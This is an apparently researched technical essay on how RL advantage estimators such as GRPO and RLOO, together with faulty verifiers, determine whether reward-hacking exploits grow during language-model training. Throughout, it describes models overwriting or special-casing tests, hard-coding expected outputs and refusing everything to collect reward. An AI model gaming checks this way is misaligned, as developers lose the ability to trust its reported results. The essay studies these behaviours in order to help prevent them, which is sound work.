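In this experiment, a wrong program passes by chance, and the verifier draws a new random result each time the model writes the same program. Over many attempts, a wrong program therefore earns less reward than a correct one and becomes less likely relative to it. An exploit that always passes earns as much reward as a correct program, so training doesn't make it less likely in this way.

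Suppose the hard prompt also has a genuine solution, and the model finds it once in 10,000 rollouts but still produces the exploit once in 1,000. The verifier accepts every correct program and only about 0.1 percent of the wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.999 and the equation predicts almost perfect learning. But if each response has its own adjustable score and the failures are many and varied, the genuine solution falls from 0.01 percent of rollouts to about 0.006 percent by the time the exploit reaches 50 percent.

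Youden's index, $J$, does not predict this. As the exploit spreads, a growing share of wrong programs pass, and $J$ falls from 0.999 toward zero but never becomes negative. Rad and colleagues allow $J$ to change during training, but even a changing $J$ does not distinguish the one wrong program that always passes from the others, which never do.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested verifier errors that a model can learn to trigger. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of long decimals, using a variant of GRPO. Random errors delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues had found. They also made the verifier accept any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy rose but leveled off too low. Accuracy fell almost to zero when the word was "python", because the models learned to write Python-like code followed by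 a made-up output.

Another test by Egashira and colleagues is evidence against using $J$ as a forecast. One verifier accepted any answer within a set distance of the true one, while a second accepted near misses only on one side. The second made fewer mistakes at the start and rejected no more correct answers, so its $J$ was higher, but training with it ended with worse results, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues think the one-sided rule taught the models to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

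### When genuine solutions also pass

An exploit faces much worse odds on a prompt that the model already solves. Take two responses that always pass, with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, on a prompt with pass rate $p$. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues give the rate at which their ratio changes under exact gradient steps when each response has its own score. Leaving out a constant, it is

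$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-p).$$

The more common response gains share as long as some rollouts still fail. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar result for GRPO and confirms it in a small simulation with three correct answers.

In the earlier example, a single genuine solution starts with a probability of 50 percent, the exploit starts at 0.1 percent, and many different failures share the rest. When the pass rate reaches 99 percent, the exploit's probability has fallen fiftyfold, to about 0.002 percent.

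GRPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO all produce this same fall. For any one group, their updates differ only in size. The average direction is also the same however many rollouts pass, because the passing rollouts are a random sample of the model's passing responses and the failing ones are a random sample of its failures. With small steps and no clipping, KL penalty or Adam, the three estimators therefore take the exploit and the genuine solution through the same sequence of probabilities at different speeds. So on a single prompt, the choice among them cannot determine which of the two comes to dominate.

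An experiment by Li and colleagues gives some support for the competition itself. They trained a tiny transformer on multiplication with a verifier that also accepted one particular wrong answer. As a control, they gave each prompt its own copy of the network, so training on one prompt could not affect another. Over training, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong, averaged over prompts, fell from about 13 percent to about 4 percent, while accuracy rose from 44 to 96 percent.

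Egashira and colleagues saw something similar in language models when they rewarded particular three-token phrases. Phrases that were rare at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers became rarer, even though any response containing them passed. The models already solved about a fifth of the problems, so genuine solutions were more common than these phrases from the start. Rare phrases that tended to accompany correct answers became more common, because training on correct answers reinforced them too.

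Lochab and colleagues go further and argue that a response much rarer than $1/G$ gets effectively no updates and cannot recover. This claim is reasonable when other responses pass, because each group that reinforces a common solution slightly lowers the rare one's probability. It is too strong when the exploit is the only way to pass, because every response in a group without the exploit then fails, so the group produces no update and doesn't lower the exploit's probability.

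The protection on easy prompts also depends on what counts as one response. Suppose genuine programs make up half of all rollouts, but are split among 1,000 different programs with a probability of 0.05 percent each. The exploit, at 0.1 percent, is then the most common single passing response, and if every program had its own score, the exploit would eventually dominate, though very slowly. In a real model, correct programs share ideas and code, so reinforcing one usually helps the others. Rad and colleagues handle this by grouping responses into "reasoning modes" before applying their equations. It is uncertain how well this works for exploits, because special-casing looks nearly the same every time while genuine solutions can vary a lot.

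Methods that preserve variety among correct answers may remove the protection altogether. Lochab and colleagues propose adding a penalty to GRPO that pushes all passing responses to a prompt toward equal probability. This raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved within 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points. But the method treats every response that the verifier accepts as correct, so on a prompt with one genuine solution and one rare exploit, it would push the model toward using the exploit half the time.

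## When one model serves many prompts: how prompt weighting can decide whether an exploit grows

The calculations so far gave each prompt its own parameters, but a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one prompt changes its behavior on others. After training their models on the arithmetic puzzles described earlier, Khalifa and colleagues tested them on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. Between 5 and 40 percent of the programs that passed the visible tests looked like exploits. The models had learned to overwrite the test in the puzzle, but on HumanEval they hard-coded the expected outputs, so a general tendency to exploit had spread rather than one particular trick.

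Sharing one model across prompts can also do harm. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes "negative interference", in which learning to solve some problems lowers a model's success on others. If an exploit helps on some prompts and hurts on others, whether it grows depends partly on how much weight the estimator gives each prompt. The choice among GRPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO can therefore change where training ends up, whereas on a single prompt it mainly changes the speed.

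### Two objectives

For pass-or-fail rewards, the expected update on a prompt with pass rate $p$ is the gradient $\nabla p$ times a weight $w(p)$. RLOO has $w=1$ on every prompt, so its expected update across prompts is the gradient of the average pass rate. The same is true, up to a constant factor, of Dr. GRPO, PPO with λ = 1, and REINFORCE++ with a steady batch divisor.

In a very large group, GRPO's mean and standard deviation are $p$ and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the expected update is

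$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla\log\pi\right]=\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big).$$

This is the arcsine objective mentioned in connection with REINFORCE++. The two families of rules therefore climb different averages over prompts $x$:

$$J_{\text{RLOO}}=\mathbb{E}_x[p_x],\qquad J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[2\arcsin\sqrt{p_x}\big].$$

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) describes GRPO as RLOO applied to a transformed reward. Raising a prompt's pass rate from 0.1 to 1.1 percent adds 0.147 to GRPO's objective, while raising it from 50 to 51 percent adds 0.020.

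Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the objective for groups of any size. If $s$ counts the passes among the other $G-1$ rollouts, GRPO's weight is

$$w_G(p)=\sum_{s=0}^{G-1}\left[\sqrt{\frac{G-1-s}{s+1}}+\sqrt{\frac{s}{G-s}}\right]\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}.$$

The first square root is the advantage the rollout would get if it passed, and the second is the size of its negative advantage if it failed. At $p=0$, the weight is $\sqrt{G-1}$, the same factor as for a very rare exploit on a single prompt. With groups of two, the weight is 1 at every pass rate, so GRPO then has the same objective as RLOO.

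Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these transformed objectives to the plain average. They compare the choice to picking one of two standard loss functions for a classifier, and note that a sufficiently flexible model can maximize all of the objectives at once by succeeding on every prompt. With a single prompt, the transform does not change the goal. With several prompts and a less flexible model, they write, its practical effects are hard to guess. Bay and Yearick similarly say that both objectives have the same endpoint, "all prompts solved". A model that cannot succeed on every prompt has to trade some prompts against others, so the endpoints can differ.

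### One exploit rate for every prompt

Suppose genuine attempts pass 70 percent of the time on three quarters of the prompts and 0.1 percent of the time on the rest. The exploit passes half the time everywhere, perhaps because it guesses at the expected output. The model has a single exploit rate $e$, which it cannot vary from prompt to prompt, and training changes nothing else. The pass rates are

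$$p_{\text{easy}}=0.7-0.2e,\qquad p_{\text{hard}}=0.001+0.499e.$$

More use of the exploit lowers the first and raises the second. The average pass rate is $0.52525-0.02525e$, which is highest with no exploit at all. GRPO's large-group objective is highest where its slope,

$$-\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{p_{\text{easy}}(1-p_{\text{easy}})}}+\frac{0.12475}{\sqrt{p_{\text{hard}}(1-p_{\text{hard}})}},$$

equals zero, and that happens at an exploit rate of about 41 percent.

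| Exploit rate | Pass rate, easy prompts | Pass rate, hard prompts | Average pass rate | Average of 2 arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | 0.1% | 52.5% | 1.503 |
| 21% | 65.8% | 10.6% | 52.0% | 1.585 |
| 41% | 61.8% | 20.6% | 51.5% | 1.592 |
| 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.571 |

Under GRPO, the share of rollouts that use an exploit would rise from zero to two in five, even though the average pass rate would fall by one percentage point. Lowering the learning rate would slow this change but not reverse it, because the learning rate scales the gains on hard prompts and the losses on easy ones by the same factor.

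Developers use finite groups, and with groups of eight, a rare exploit would start to grow under GRPO but not under RLOO. Each extra unit of exploit rate lowers reward by 0.2 on an easy prompt and raises it by 0.499 on a hard one, so the exploit grows only if the hard prompts together carry more than 40 percent as much weight as the easy ones together. Under RLOO they carry a third as much, because there are a third as many of them. GRPO gives each hard prompt a weight of 2.64 and each easy one 1.96, which raises the ratio to 45 percent.

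| Rule | Total weight of hard prompts relative to easy ones, with a rare exploit | Where the exploit rate settles |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, Dr. GRPO, PPO with λ = 1, fixed batch divisor | 33% | 0 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 35% | 0 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 45% | About 21% |
| GRPO, groups of 64 | 120% | About 40% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 480% | About 41% |

With groups of eight, the exploit would grow very slowly under GRPO because gains on the hard prompts and losses on the easy ones nearly cancel. The net push on a rare exploit is about 75 times weaker than GRPO's push on a prompt where only the exploit passes. Under RLOO, the exploit would decline just as slowly. A training run of ordinary length might end before either method had moved the exploit rate much from 0.1 percent. As group size increases, the net push approaches a limit about 100 times larger than with groups of eight.

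### How much depends on the numbers

The two objectives lead to different outcomes only for exploits with middling pass rates. If the exploit passed more than 52.5 percent of the time, it would beat genuine attempts on average and grow under every rule in the table. If it passed less than 48 percent of the time, it would shrink when rare, even under GRPO with groups of eight. With very large groups, the range where the outcomes differ widens to 12 to 52.5 percent. A program that special-cases the tests and always passes is outside this range, so dropping the division would not stop it from spreading.

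The share of hard prompts matters in the same way. With groups of eight and an exploit that passes half the time, RLOO and GRPO push in opposite directions only if between 23 and 29 percent of the prompts are hard. A developer could therefore move into or out of that range by changing the mix of training data, without changing the estimator.

Some rules emphasize hard prompts even more than GRPO does. With γ = 1, *F-GRPO* multiplies GRPO's advantages by the share of the group that failed. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, in large groups, this weighting amounts to maximizing $\arcsin\sqrt p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In the example, that objective is highest at an exploit rate of about 87 percent. Davis and Recht show that rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model only on rollouts that pass, comes close to maximizing the average of $\log p$. In the example, that average also peaks at about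 87 percent.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also work against an exploit, because the arcsine is as steep near 1 as it is near 0. Suppose genuine attempts pass 99.9 percent of the time on half the prompts and 55 percent on the other half, while the exploit passes 80 percent of the time on both. The exploit raises the average pass rate, so RLOO makes it more common. GRPO with groups of eight gives extra weight to the drop in pass rate on the nearly perfect prompts, so a rare exploit becomes rarer. The division favors whatever helps on prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1, so it has no general tendency to promote exploits.

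### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that the model uses the exploit equally often on every prompt. Under either objective, a model that could tell easy prompts from hard ones would learn to use the exploit only on the hard ones. Liu (2026) proves a more general result in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*. If each prompt has its own independent policy and training follows the exact gradient, no prompt's pass rate ever falls. With exact gradients, then, a prompt's pass rate can fall only if prompts share strategies.

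In Liu's model, as in the example, the policy mixes several strategies and uses the same mix on every prompt. When each strategy is the only way to solve certain prompts, every update that raises the average pass rate lowers success on at least one prompt. The training objective determines which prompts get worse. Liu treats GRPO's division as a small correction to training on the average pass rate, and found GRPO almost identical to that training in numerical tests. The approximation requires the divisor to vary little, so it fails when some prompts have a pass rate of 0.1 percent and others 70 percent.

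Real models probably fall between these extremes. They can recognize some prompts as hard, but, as the HumanEval results showed, they also carry behavior from one task to another. The more a model can confine the exploit to hard prompts, the less the weighting of easy prompts matters.

The example also holds genuine skill fixed. In real training, genuine attempts improve, so compared with them the exploit loses more reward on easy prompts and gains less on hard ones. The example omits the KL penalty and clipping, and it assumes every batch contains the same mixture of prompts. If the mixture varied between batches, REINFORCE++ could favor the hard prompts too.

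### Exploits that few or many prompts accept

The multiplication experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* was mainly meant to study sharing. Li and colleagues had a transformer with about 100,000 parameters multiply two digits from 2 to 9. That gives 64 prompts and 100 possible two-digit answers, few enough to compute the probability of every answer exactly. The wrong answer that the verifier accepted on each prompt represents an exploit that always passes.

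The experiment varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer, from a different one for each prompt to a single string for all 64. The verifier always accepted one wrong answer per prompt, so its error rate was the same in every condition. Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues trained the model on examples in which 3 percent of the answers were the accepted wrong ones. The share of rewarded answers that were wrong, which they call the *hack fraction*, started at about 0.128.

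Each prompt pushes a given wrong answer up or down. Where the verifier accepts the answer, its advantage is $1-V$, with $V$ the pass rate; where the verifier rejects it, the advantage is $-V$. If all prompts have the same pass rate, produce the answer equally often and influence each other equally, the total push is roughly proportional to

$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V,$$

where $u$ is the share of prompts that accept the answer. An answer accepted on 30 percent of prompts would thus gain from sharing while the pass rate is below 30 percent and lose from it afterward. Li and colleagues present this as only one part of the effect. In their measurements the rest was about as large, and the formula, even with a correction for the number of prompts, did no better than chance at predicting the direction on individual prompts.

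The main results are in the direction the argument predicts. Li and colleagues first trained with exact updates, which average over all possible answers and use each prompt's mean reward as the baseline. RLOO and Dr. GRPO would make the same updates on average. When only one prompt accepted each wrong answer, the hack fraction fell by 0.104, to 0.025, and 97 percent of answers were correct. When all prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the hack fraction rose by 0.028, to 0.160, and 84 percent of answers were correct.

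The second figure is uncertain because the ten runs ended with hack fractions from 0.02 to 0.56, and their median was slightly below the starting value. The evidence that a widely accepted wrong answer fares better than a narrowly accepted one is much stronger than the evidence that the widely accepted one grows.

The earlier control, which gave each prompt its own copy of the network, supports the explanation. Without shared parameters, the number of prompts that accepted the same wrong answer made almost no difference, and the hack fraction fell even when every prompt accepted it.

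Whether an exploit grows also depends on how often the model produces it on each prompt before reinforcement learning. In a variant, Li and colleagues started from a model that produced the shared wrong answer about equally often on every prompt, whether or not the verifier accepted it there. Even when the verifier accepted the answer on half of the prompts, training with shared parameters suppressed it more strongly than training with separate parameters did. The model often gave the answer on prompts where the verifier rejected it, so training had many samples to penalize.

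Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why studies of language models disagree about whether training amplifies reward hacking. An exploit that edits the test file works on every prompt, while one that relies on a gap in a single task's tests works only on that task. They have not tested the idea on a language model. If they are right, special-casing is more dangerous when the same code works on many tasks than when each task needs its own trick.

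A developer can also use the result to decide which verifier errors to fix first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that each removed 64 accepted wrong answers, one per prompt. Accuracy was 8 points higher after removing the wrong answer that all prompts shared than after removing 64 separate ones, and the gap was 38 points at a larger learning rate. Counting verifier errors before training would not have revealed this difference, because both repairs removed the same number.

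### Why the GRPO result does not isolate the division

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary GRPO, sampling eight answers per prompt and dividing by the group standard deviation. The hack fraction fell by 0.103 when only one prompt accepted each wrong answer and rose by 0.663 when all of them did. The average change crossed zero when about 27 percent of the prompts accepted the same wrong answer.

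The jump from +0.028 to +0.663 may not be due to the division alone. The GRPO runs also replaced exact averages with samples of eight, and the result depends heavily on the learning rate.

| Training method | Learning rate | One prompt accepts the answer | All prompts accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact updates, Adam | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Exact updates, Adam | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
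| Exact updates, Adam | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Sampled GRPO | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| Sampled GRPO | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| Sampled GRPO | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |
| Exact updates, plain gradient steps | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |

Tripling the learning rate under exact updates raises the result from +0.028 to +0.600, nearly as much as switching to GRPO does. Replacing Adam with plain gradient steps gives +0.867, again with no division. The headline figures use the smallest learning rate that gets nearly the best reward in each run, so the learning rate can differ between runs.

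The two methods differ greatly at a learning rate of 0.001 but hardly differ at 0.0003. Sampling could explain the gap at 0.001, since chance decides which passing answers are reinforced early. The division could also explain it, because it gives more weight to prompts the model rarely solves, where fewer correct answers compete with the shared wrong one. Separating these explanations would require running GRPO with and without the division on the same samples of eight, at several learning rates. Li and colleagues used the GRPO runs to check that the effect of sharing was robust, and did not claim to have tested the division.

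The task also lacks the conflict in the worked example. When all 64 prompts accept the same wrong answer, a model that always gives that answer passes every prompt, and so does a model that always multiplies correctly. Both models maximize the average pass rate and the arcsine objective. Training could reach either one, depending on the path it takes, so even a clean comparison on this task would not test whether the division changes which policy scores highest.

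### The same distortion in probability forecasts

Forecasting provides cleaner evidence that the division can change where training ends up. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. This is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a forecaster gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability.

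The first experiment used 20 categories of artificial questions, each category with its own true probability, and a model that chose among forecasts from 1 to 99 percent. After training with GRPO, the model predicted 1 percent whenever the true probability was below one half and 99 percent whenever it was above. With PPO, RLOO or GRPO without the division, it learned to state probabilities close to the true ones.

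The second experiment trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The table shows the calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the event occurred.

| | Artificial questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

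All four rules chose the likelier outcome about equally often, with accuracies of 75 percent on the artificial questions and 67 or 68 percent on the gene experiments, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference between them.

The cause resembles the one in the shared-exploit example, except that the groups differ in outcome instead of difficulty. All forecasts in a group face the same outcome, and GRPO divides by the spread of their scores for that outcome. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to events with any number of outcomes. In large groups, they prove, GRPO pushes the model as if outcome $k$ had a probability proportional to

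$$\frac{q_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $q_k$ is its true probability and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the scores when it occurs.

Take an event with a true probability of 70 percent and a model whose forecasts cluster closely around 70 percent. Small differences between forecasts change the logarithmic score 7/3 times as much when the event does not happen as when it does. GRPO therefore divides the "no" groups by a larger number, and trains the model as if the probability were

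$$\frac{0.7\times0.7}{0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3}\approx 84\%.$$

Once the forecasts reach 84 percent, the same calculation gives a target of about 93 percent, and repeating it pushes them toward certainty. The forecasts do not stay at the honest value, and a smaller learning rate would only delay their move away from it.

Ye and colleagues tested the division on GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model that searched old news and forecast real events. They measured the Brier score, a squared error that runs from 0 to 2, with lower values better. When the Brier score was also the reward, the model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. Part of that gap came from invalidly formatted forecasts, which received the worst possible score. There were 121 of these among 3,188 forecasts with the division and 3 without it. With a logarithmic reward, invalid forecasts were rare in both cases, but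 the model still scored 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. Among valid forecasts, the division made the model too confident, while accuracy did not differ significantly. The significance tests cover variation between questions but not between training runs.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) keeps GRPO's group mean but drops the division by the group's standard deviation to preserve the scoring rule's incentives.

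A related effect appears when a rollout's reward depends on the other rollouts in its group, as with a bonus for giving a different answer. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates where training should settle with such a bonus. With groups of four, the division moves the predicted value from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model settled at 0.695. With groups of eight, the predicted shift is smaller, from 0.792 to 0.713, and the model settled at 0.717.

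None of these models was exploiting a faulty verifier, so the results are only analogous to reward hacking. But they do show, in trained language models, that dividing by the spread of a group's rewards can change the behavior that training settles on.

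## Experiments that change the estimator under a hackable reward

Very few experiments change the advantage estimator while a model trains on a reward it can exploit. In one of the two most direct experiments, GRPO led to less hacking than RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the other, GRPO led to less hacking once the researchers removed that division. The two results are compatible because the exploits received very different rewards. Neither experiment used a pass-or-fail reward, so they are weak evidence about programs that special-case the tests.

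### A refusal that pays five points

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images and text as input, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. To compare algorithms, they used a deliberately bad reward that gives 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, whatever the question. Any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot" gets 1 point, and everything else gets −1. Responses of more than 15 words also lose half a point for every five extra words. A model can therefore get the maximum reward by answering every question with that one refusal sentence.

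They trained models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters for two passes through 500 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt. A much larger model then judged their responses to 500 test prompts. It counted needless refusals as hacking, but not correct refusals of risky requests.

Across the three model sizes, the hacking rate was 48 to 53 percent with GRPO and 67 to 68 percent with RLOO. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2 percent in the smallest model to 48.5 and then 45.5 percent in the larger ones. RLOO also worsened responses to harmless questions the most. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the judge scored 86.1 percent of these responses lower than the model's responses before reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues conclude that GRPO is the safest choice when a reward may be unreliable, and that developers should avoid RLOO.

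The gap between GRPO and RLOO is unlikely to be due to chance. With 500 test responses, the sampling error on each rate is about two percentage points, and the order was the same at all three sizes. But the experiment changed more than the estimator, and its reward favors GRPO in a way that a pass-or-fail reward would not.

### How the size of the reward reverses the order

RLOO's advantages grow in proportion to the rewards, while GRPO's do not. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight is the refusal that gets a reward of 5, and the other seven get −1. RLOO subtracts the average of the other seven rewards from 5, which gives an advantage of 6. GRPO subtracts the group mean of −0.25 and divides by the standard deviation of 1.98, which gives $5.25/1.98=2.65$. If the rewards are 0 and 1 instead, a single passing rollout in the group gets an advantage of 1 under RLOO and still gets 2.65 under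 GRPO.

With Yao and colleagues' reward, RLOO gives the exploit more than twice the advantage that GRPO does, but with a pass-or-fail reward it gives less than half as much as GRPO. All three algorithms had the same learning rate, so with plain gradient steps the larger advantage alone would make the refusal spread faster under RLOO.

The figure of 6 assumes that Swift, the library Yao and colleagues used for training, does not rescale RLOO's advantages. Swift's documentation page *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)* describes the leave-one-out baseline as an alternative to GRPO's normalization by the group mean and standard deviation. If Swift divided RLOO's advantages by the group standard deviation, a lone refusal would get 3.02, only one seventh more than under GRPO, and the difference in hacking would need another explanation.

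A constant difference in scale may also matter less than these numbers suggest, because Adam cancels most of it. But the rules also differ in how they weight one group against another, which Adam cannot cancel, and the length penalty makes that difference very large here.

An ordinary 115-word answer is 100 words over the limit, so it loses 10 points and its reward is −11. If a group contains one rewarded refusal and seven such answers, RLOO gives the refusal an advantage of 16. Another group might contain four 105-word answers with a reward of −10 each and four 115-word answers with a reward of −11 each. The table shows the advantage of the refusal in the first group and of a 105-word answer in the second.

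| Group of eight | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail reward, one pass | 1.00 | 2.65 |
| Pass-or-fail reward, four passes | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| One paid refusal, seven responses at −1 | 6.00 | 2.65 |
| One paid refusal, seven 115-word answers | 16.00 | 2.65 |
| Four 105-word answers, four 115-word answers | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Under RLOO, the refusal among long answers gets 28 times the advantage of a slightly shorter answer in the last group, compared with 2.65 times under GRPO. Changing the learning rate cannot remove that difference. But with pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation favors the rare pass.

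Yao and colleagues attribute their result to GRPO's normalization, which they say "dilutes extreme reward signals." The arithmetic supports this for their reward. But a verifier that returns only 0 or 1 has no extreme rewards to dilute, so their advice to prefer GRPO does not apply to such a verifier.

### What else changed between the runs

In the settings that Yao and colleagues list, DAPO uses the same advantage formula as GRPO but averages the loss over tokens differently and sets an explicit clipping range of 0.2. The smallest model hacked about as much with DAPO as with RLOO, and at least 14 points more than with GRPO. Changes outside the estimator can therefore produce a gap about as large as the one between GRPO and RLOO.

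It is not clear why DAPO had this effect. GRPO's averaging within each response gives extra weight to every token of a short passing response, which should, if anything, have helped the short refusal. Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's better results in larger models to "decoupled clipping", which sets separate limits for raising and lowering a token's probability, but their settings list only one limit.

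The KL penalty also worked differently. Yao and colleagues subtracted it from the reward for RLOO. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a different library, a penalty subtracted this way changes the advantage but sends no gradient of its own through the model. GRPO usually adds the penalty to the loss, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the advantages but not the penalty. With the standard deviations in the two refusal groups above, that makes the penalty two to five times as strong relative to the reward.

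Even at that strength, with a coefficient of 0.04, the penalty was probably too weak to stop the refusal. If the starting model gave the refusal once in a thousand responses, always giving it would produce a KL divergence of about 6.9, which would lower the reward by 0.28 points under RLOO. A penalty five times as strong would lower it by about 1.5 points, while switching to the refusal gains at least 6 points over an ordinary answer.

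Both algorithms should therefore approach the same endpoint if training continues, and the reported gap may be a difference in speed. In the smallest model, training reward rose fastest with RLOO and slowest with GRPO. RLOO's rate was nearly identical at all three sizes, which might mean that the models trained with it had already collapsed completely. A model that refuses everything would still score below 100 percent, because the judge accepts correct refusals. Training GRPO longer would show whether it reaches the same level.

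This was probably not a test of a rare exploit either. The starting models had already been fine-tuned for a task that includes refusing risky requests, so refusals were probably fairly common from the start.

Separate experiments in the same project kept GRPO and changed the reward. The original reward depended mainly on whether the model refused. Adding a comparison with a reference answer removed part of the incentive to hack and lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's hacking rate from 42.6 to 25.5 percent, a drop about as large as the gap between GRPO and RLOO.

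### Image generators without the division

*GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) removed only the division by the standard deviation, which makes its comparison cleaner. It trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, on two tasks. One reward measured how accurately an image reproduced the requested text, and the other checked whether the image contained the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. GRPO sampled 24 images per prompt.

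Neither task has a single exploit to count. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a standard definition that fits this situation, in which a reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true objective. To look for that pattern, He and colleagues used measures the model had not trained on, including an aesthetic score, the human-preference model HPSv3, and the diversity of images made from the same prompt. Higher is better in every column.

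| | Training reward | Aesthetic score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text task** | | | | |
| Before training | 0.58 | 5.07 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO | 0.93 | 4.67 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.92 | 4.88 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Same, with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 5.08 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| **Object task** | | | | |
| Before training | 0.63 | 5.07 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO | 0.95 | 4.80 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
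| GRPO without the division | 0.94 | 4.91 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Same, with a KL penalty | 0.81 | 5.15 | 10.17 | 21.73 |

Removing the division improved every outside measure in the table, but not by much. It recovered about half of the lost aesthetic score on the text task and two fifths on the object task, but only 13 and 6 percent of the lost HPSv3 score, respectively. He et al. say this change is not enough to solve reward hacking. The KL penalty restored nearly all of the lost quality but lowered the training reward.

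They explain the benefit by noting that reward models often give similar images almost equal scores. The standard deviation within a group is then close to zero, and dividing by it turns tiny, often meaningless differences into full-sized advantages. Their setup probably makes this worse, because all the images in a group start from the same noise and so tend to look alike.

In the text task, this could continue after the model has learned almost everything it can from the reward. Suppose 23 of 24 images reproduce the text perfectly and get a reward of 1, while the last has one wrong letter in ten and gets 0.9. GRPO gives that image an advantage of −4.8, the same as it would get for a reward of 0. Without division by the standard deviation, its advantage is −0.096, so the updates shrink as the rewards converge.

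The hyperparameters stayed the same, and because these rewards lie between 0 and 1, removing the division at least halves every advantage. Part of the improvement may therefore come from training less once the reward is near its maximum, as early stopping would. The two rules reached almost the same training reward, though, so it is unlikely that one was far behind. He and colleagues report one value for each rule, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

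### Small differences and noisy rewards

GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, so a lone rollout that scores above seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.65 whatever the margin. Without the division, its advantage is seven eighths of the margin. If an exploit scores 6 points more than the alternatives, as in the refusal test, the division shrinks its advantage. If it scores 0.1 more, the division enlarges its advantage thirtyfold. Whether the division slows an exploit therefore depends on how large the exploit's margin is compared with the differences between rewards on other prompts.

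Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, analyze the case of small margins. They write each reward as the response's real quality plus noise, $r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i$, where the noise has variance $\tau^2$. GRPO then divides by a standard deviation whose square is roughly

$$\sigma_r^2\approx\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2.$$

Suppose the noise level is τ = 0.1, and the responses to one prompt differ in quality with a standard deviation of 1, while the responses to another are all equally good. Without the division, the advantages on the second prompt are about a tenth as large as on the first. The division gives the advantages on both prompts the same typical size, even though those on the second are entirely noise.

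Their experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts, with a reward model scoring eight responses to each. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7 to 52.6 percent on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, and from 61.1 to 68.1 percent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, another benchmark. The error ranges of the two Arena-Hard scores overlap slightly. The change also raised the AlpacaEval win rates of two variants that rewarded diverse responses, by 5.3 and 3.5 points.

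Either less exploitation of the reward model or less noisy training could explain the better scores on outside benchmarks, and the experiment did not separate the two. An exploit differs from noise because it raises the reward every time, but the division enlarges both in the same way whenever the other responses have nearly equal scores.

Pass-or-fail rewards mostly avoid this problem, because the standard deviation of a group with both passes and failures cannot be close to zero. The same researchers found that dividing by it neither helped nor hurt on math problems with such rewards.

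Many coding tasks fall in between, because they give partial credit for each test passed. Suppose a program hard-codes the answer to one of ten tests, and the other seven programs in its group pass none. RLOO turns its reward of 0.1 into an advantage of 0.1, but GRPO gives it 2.65, the same advantage it would get for passing all ten tests.

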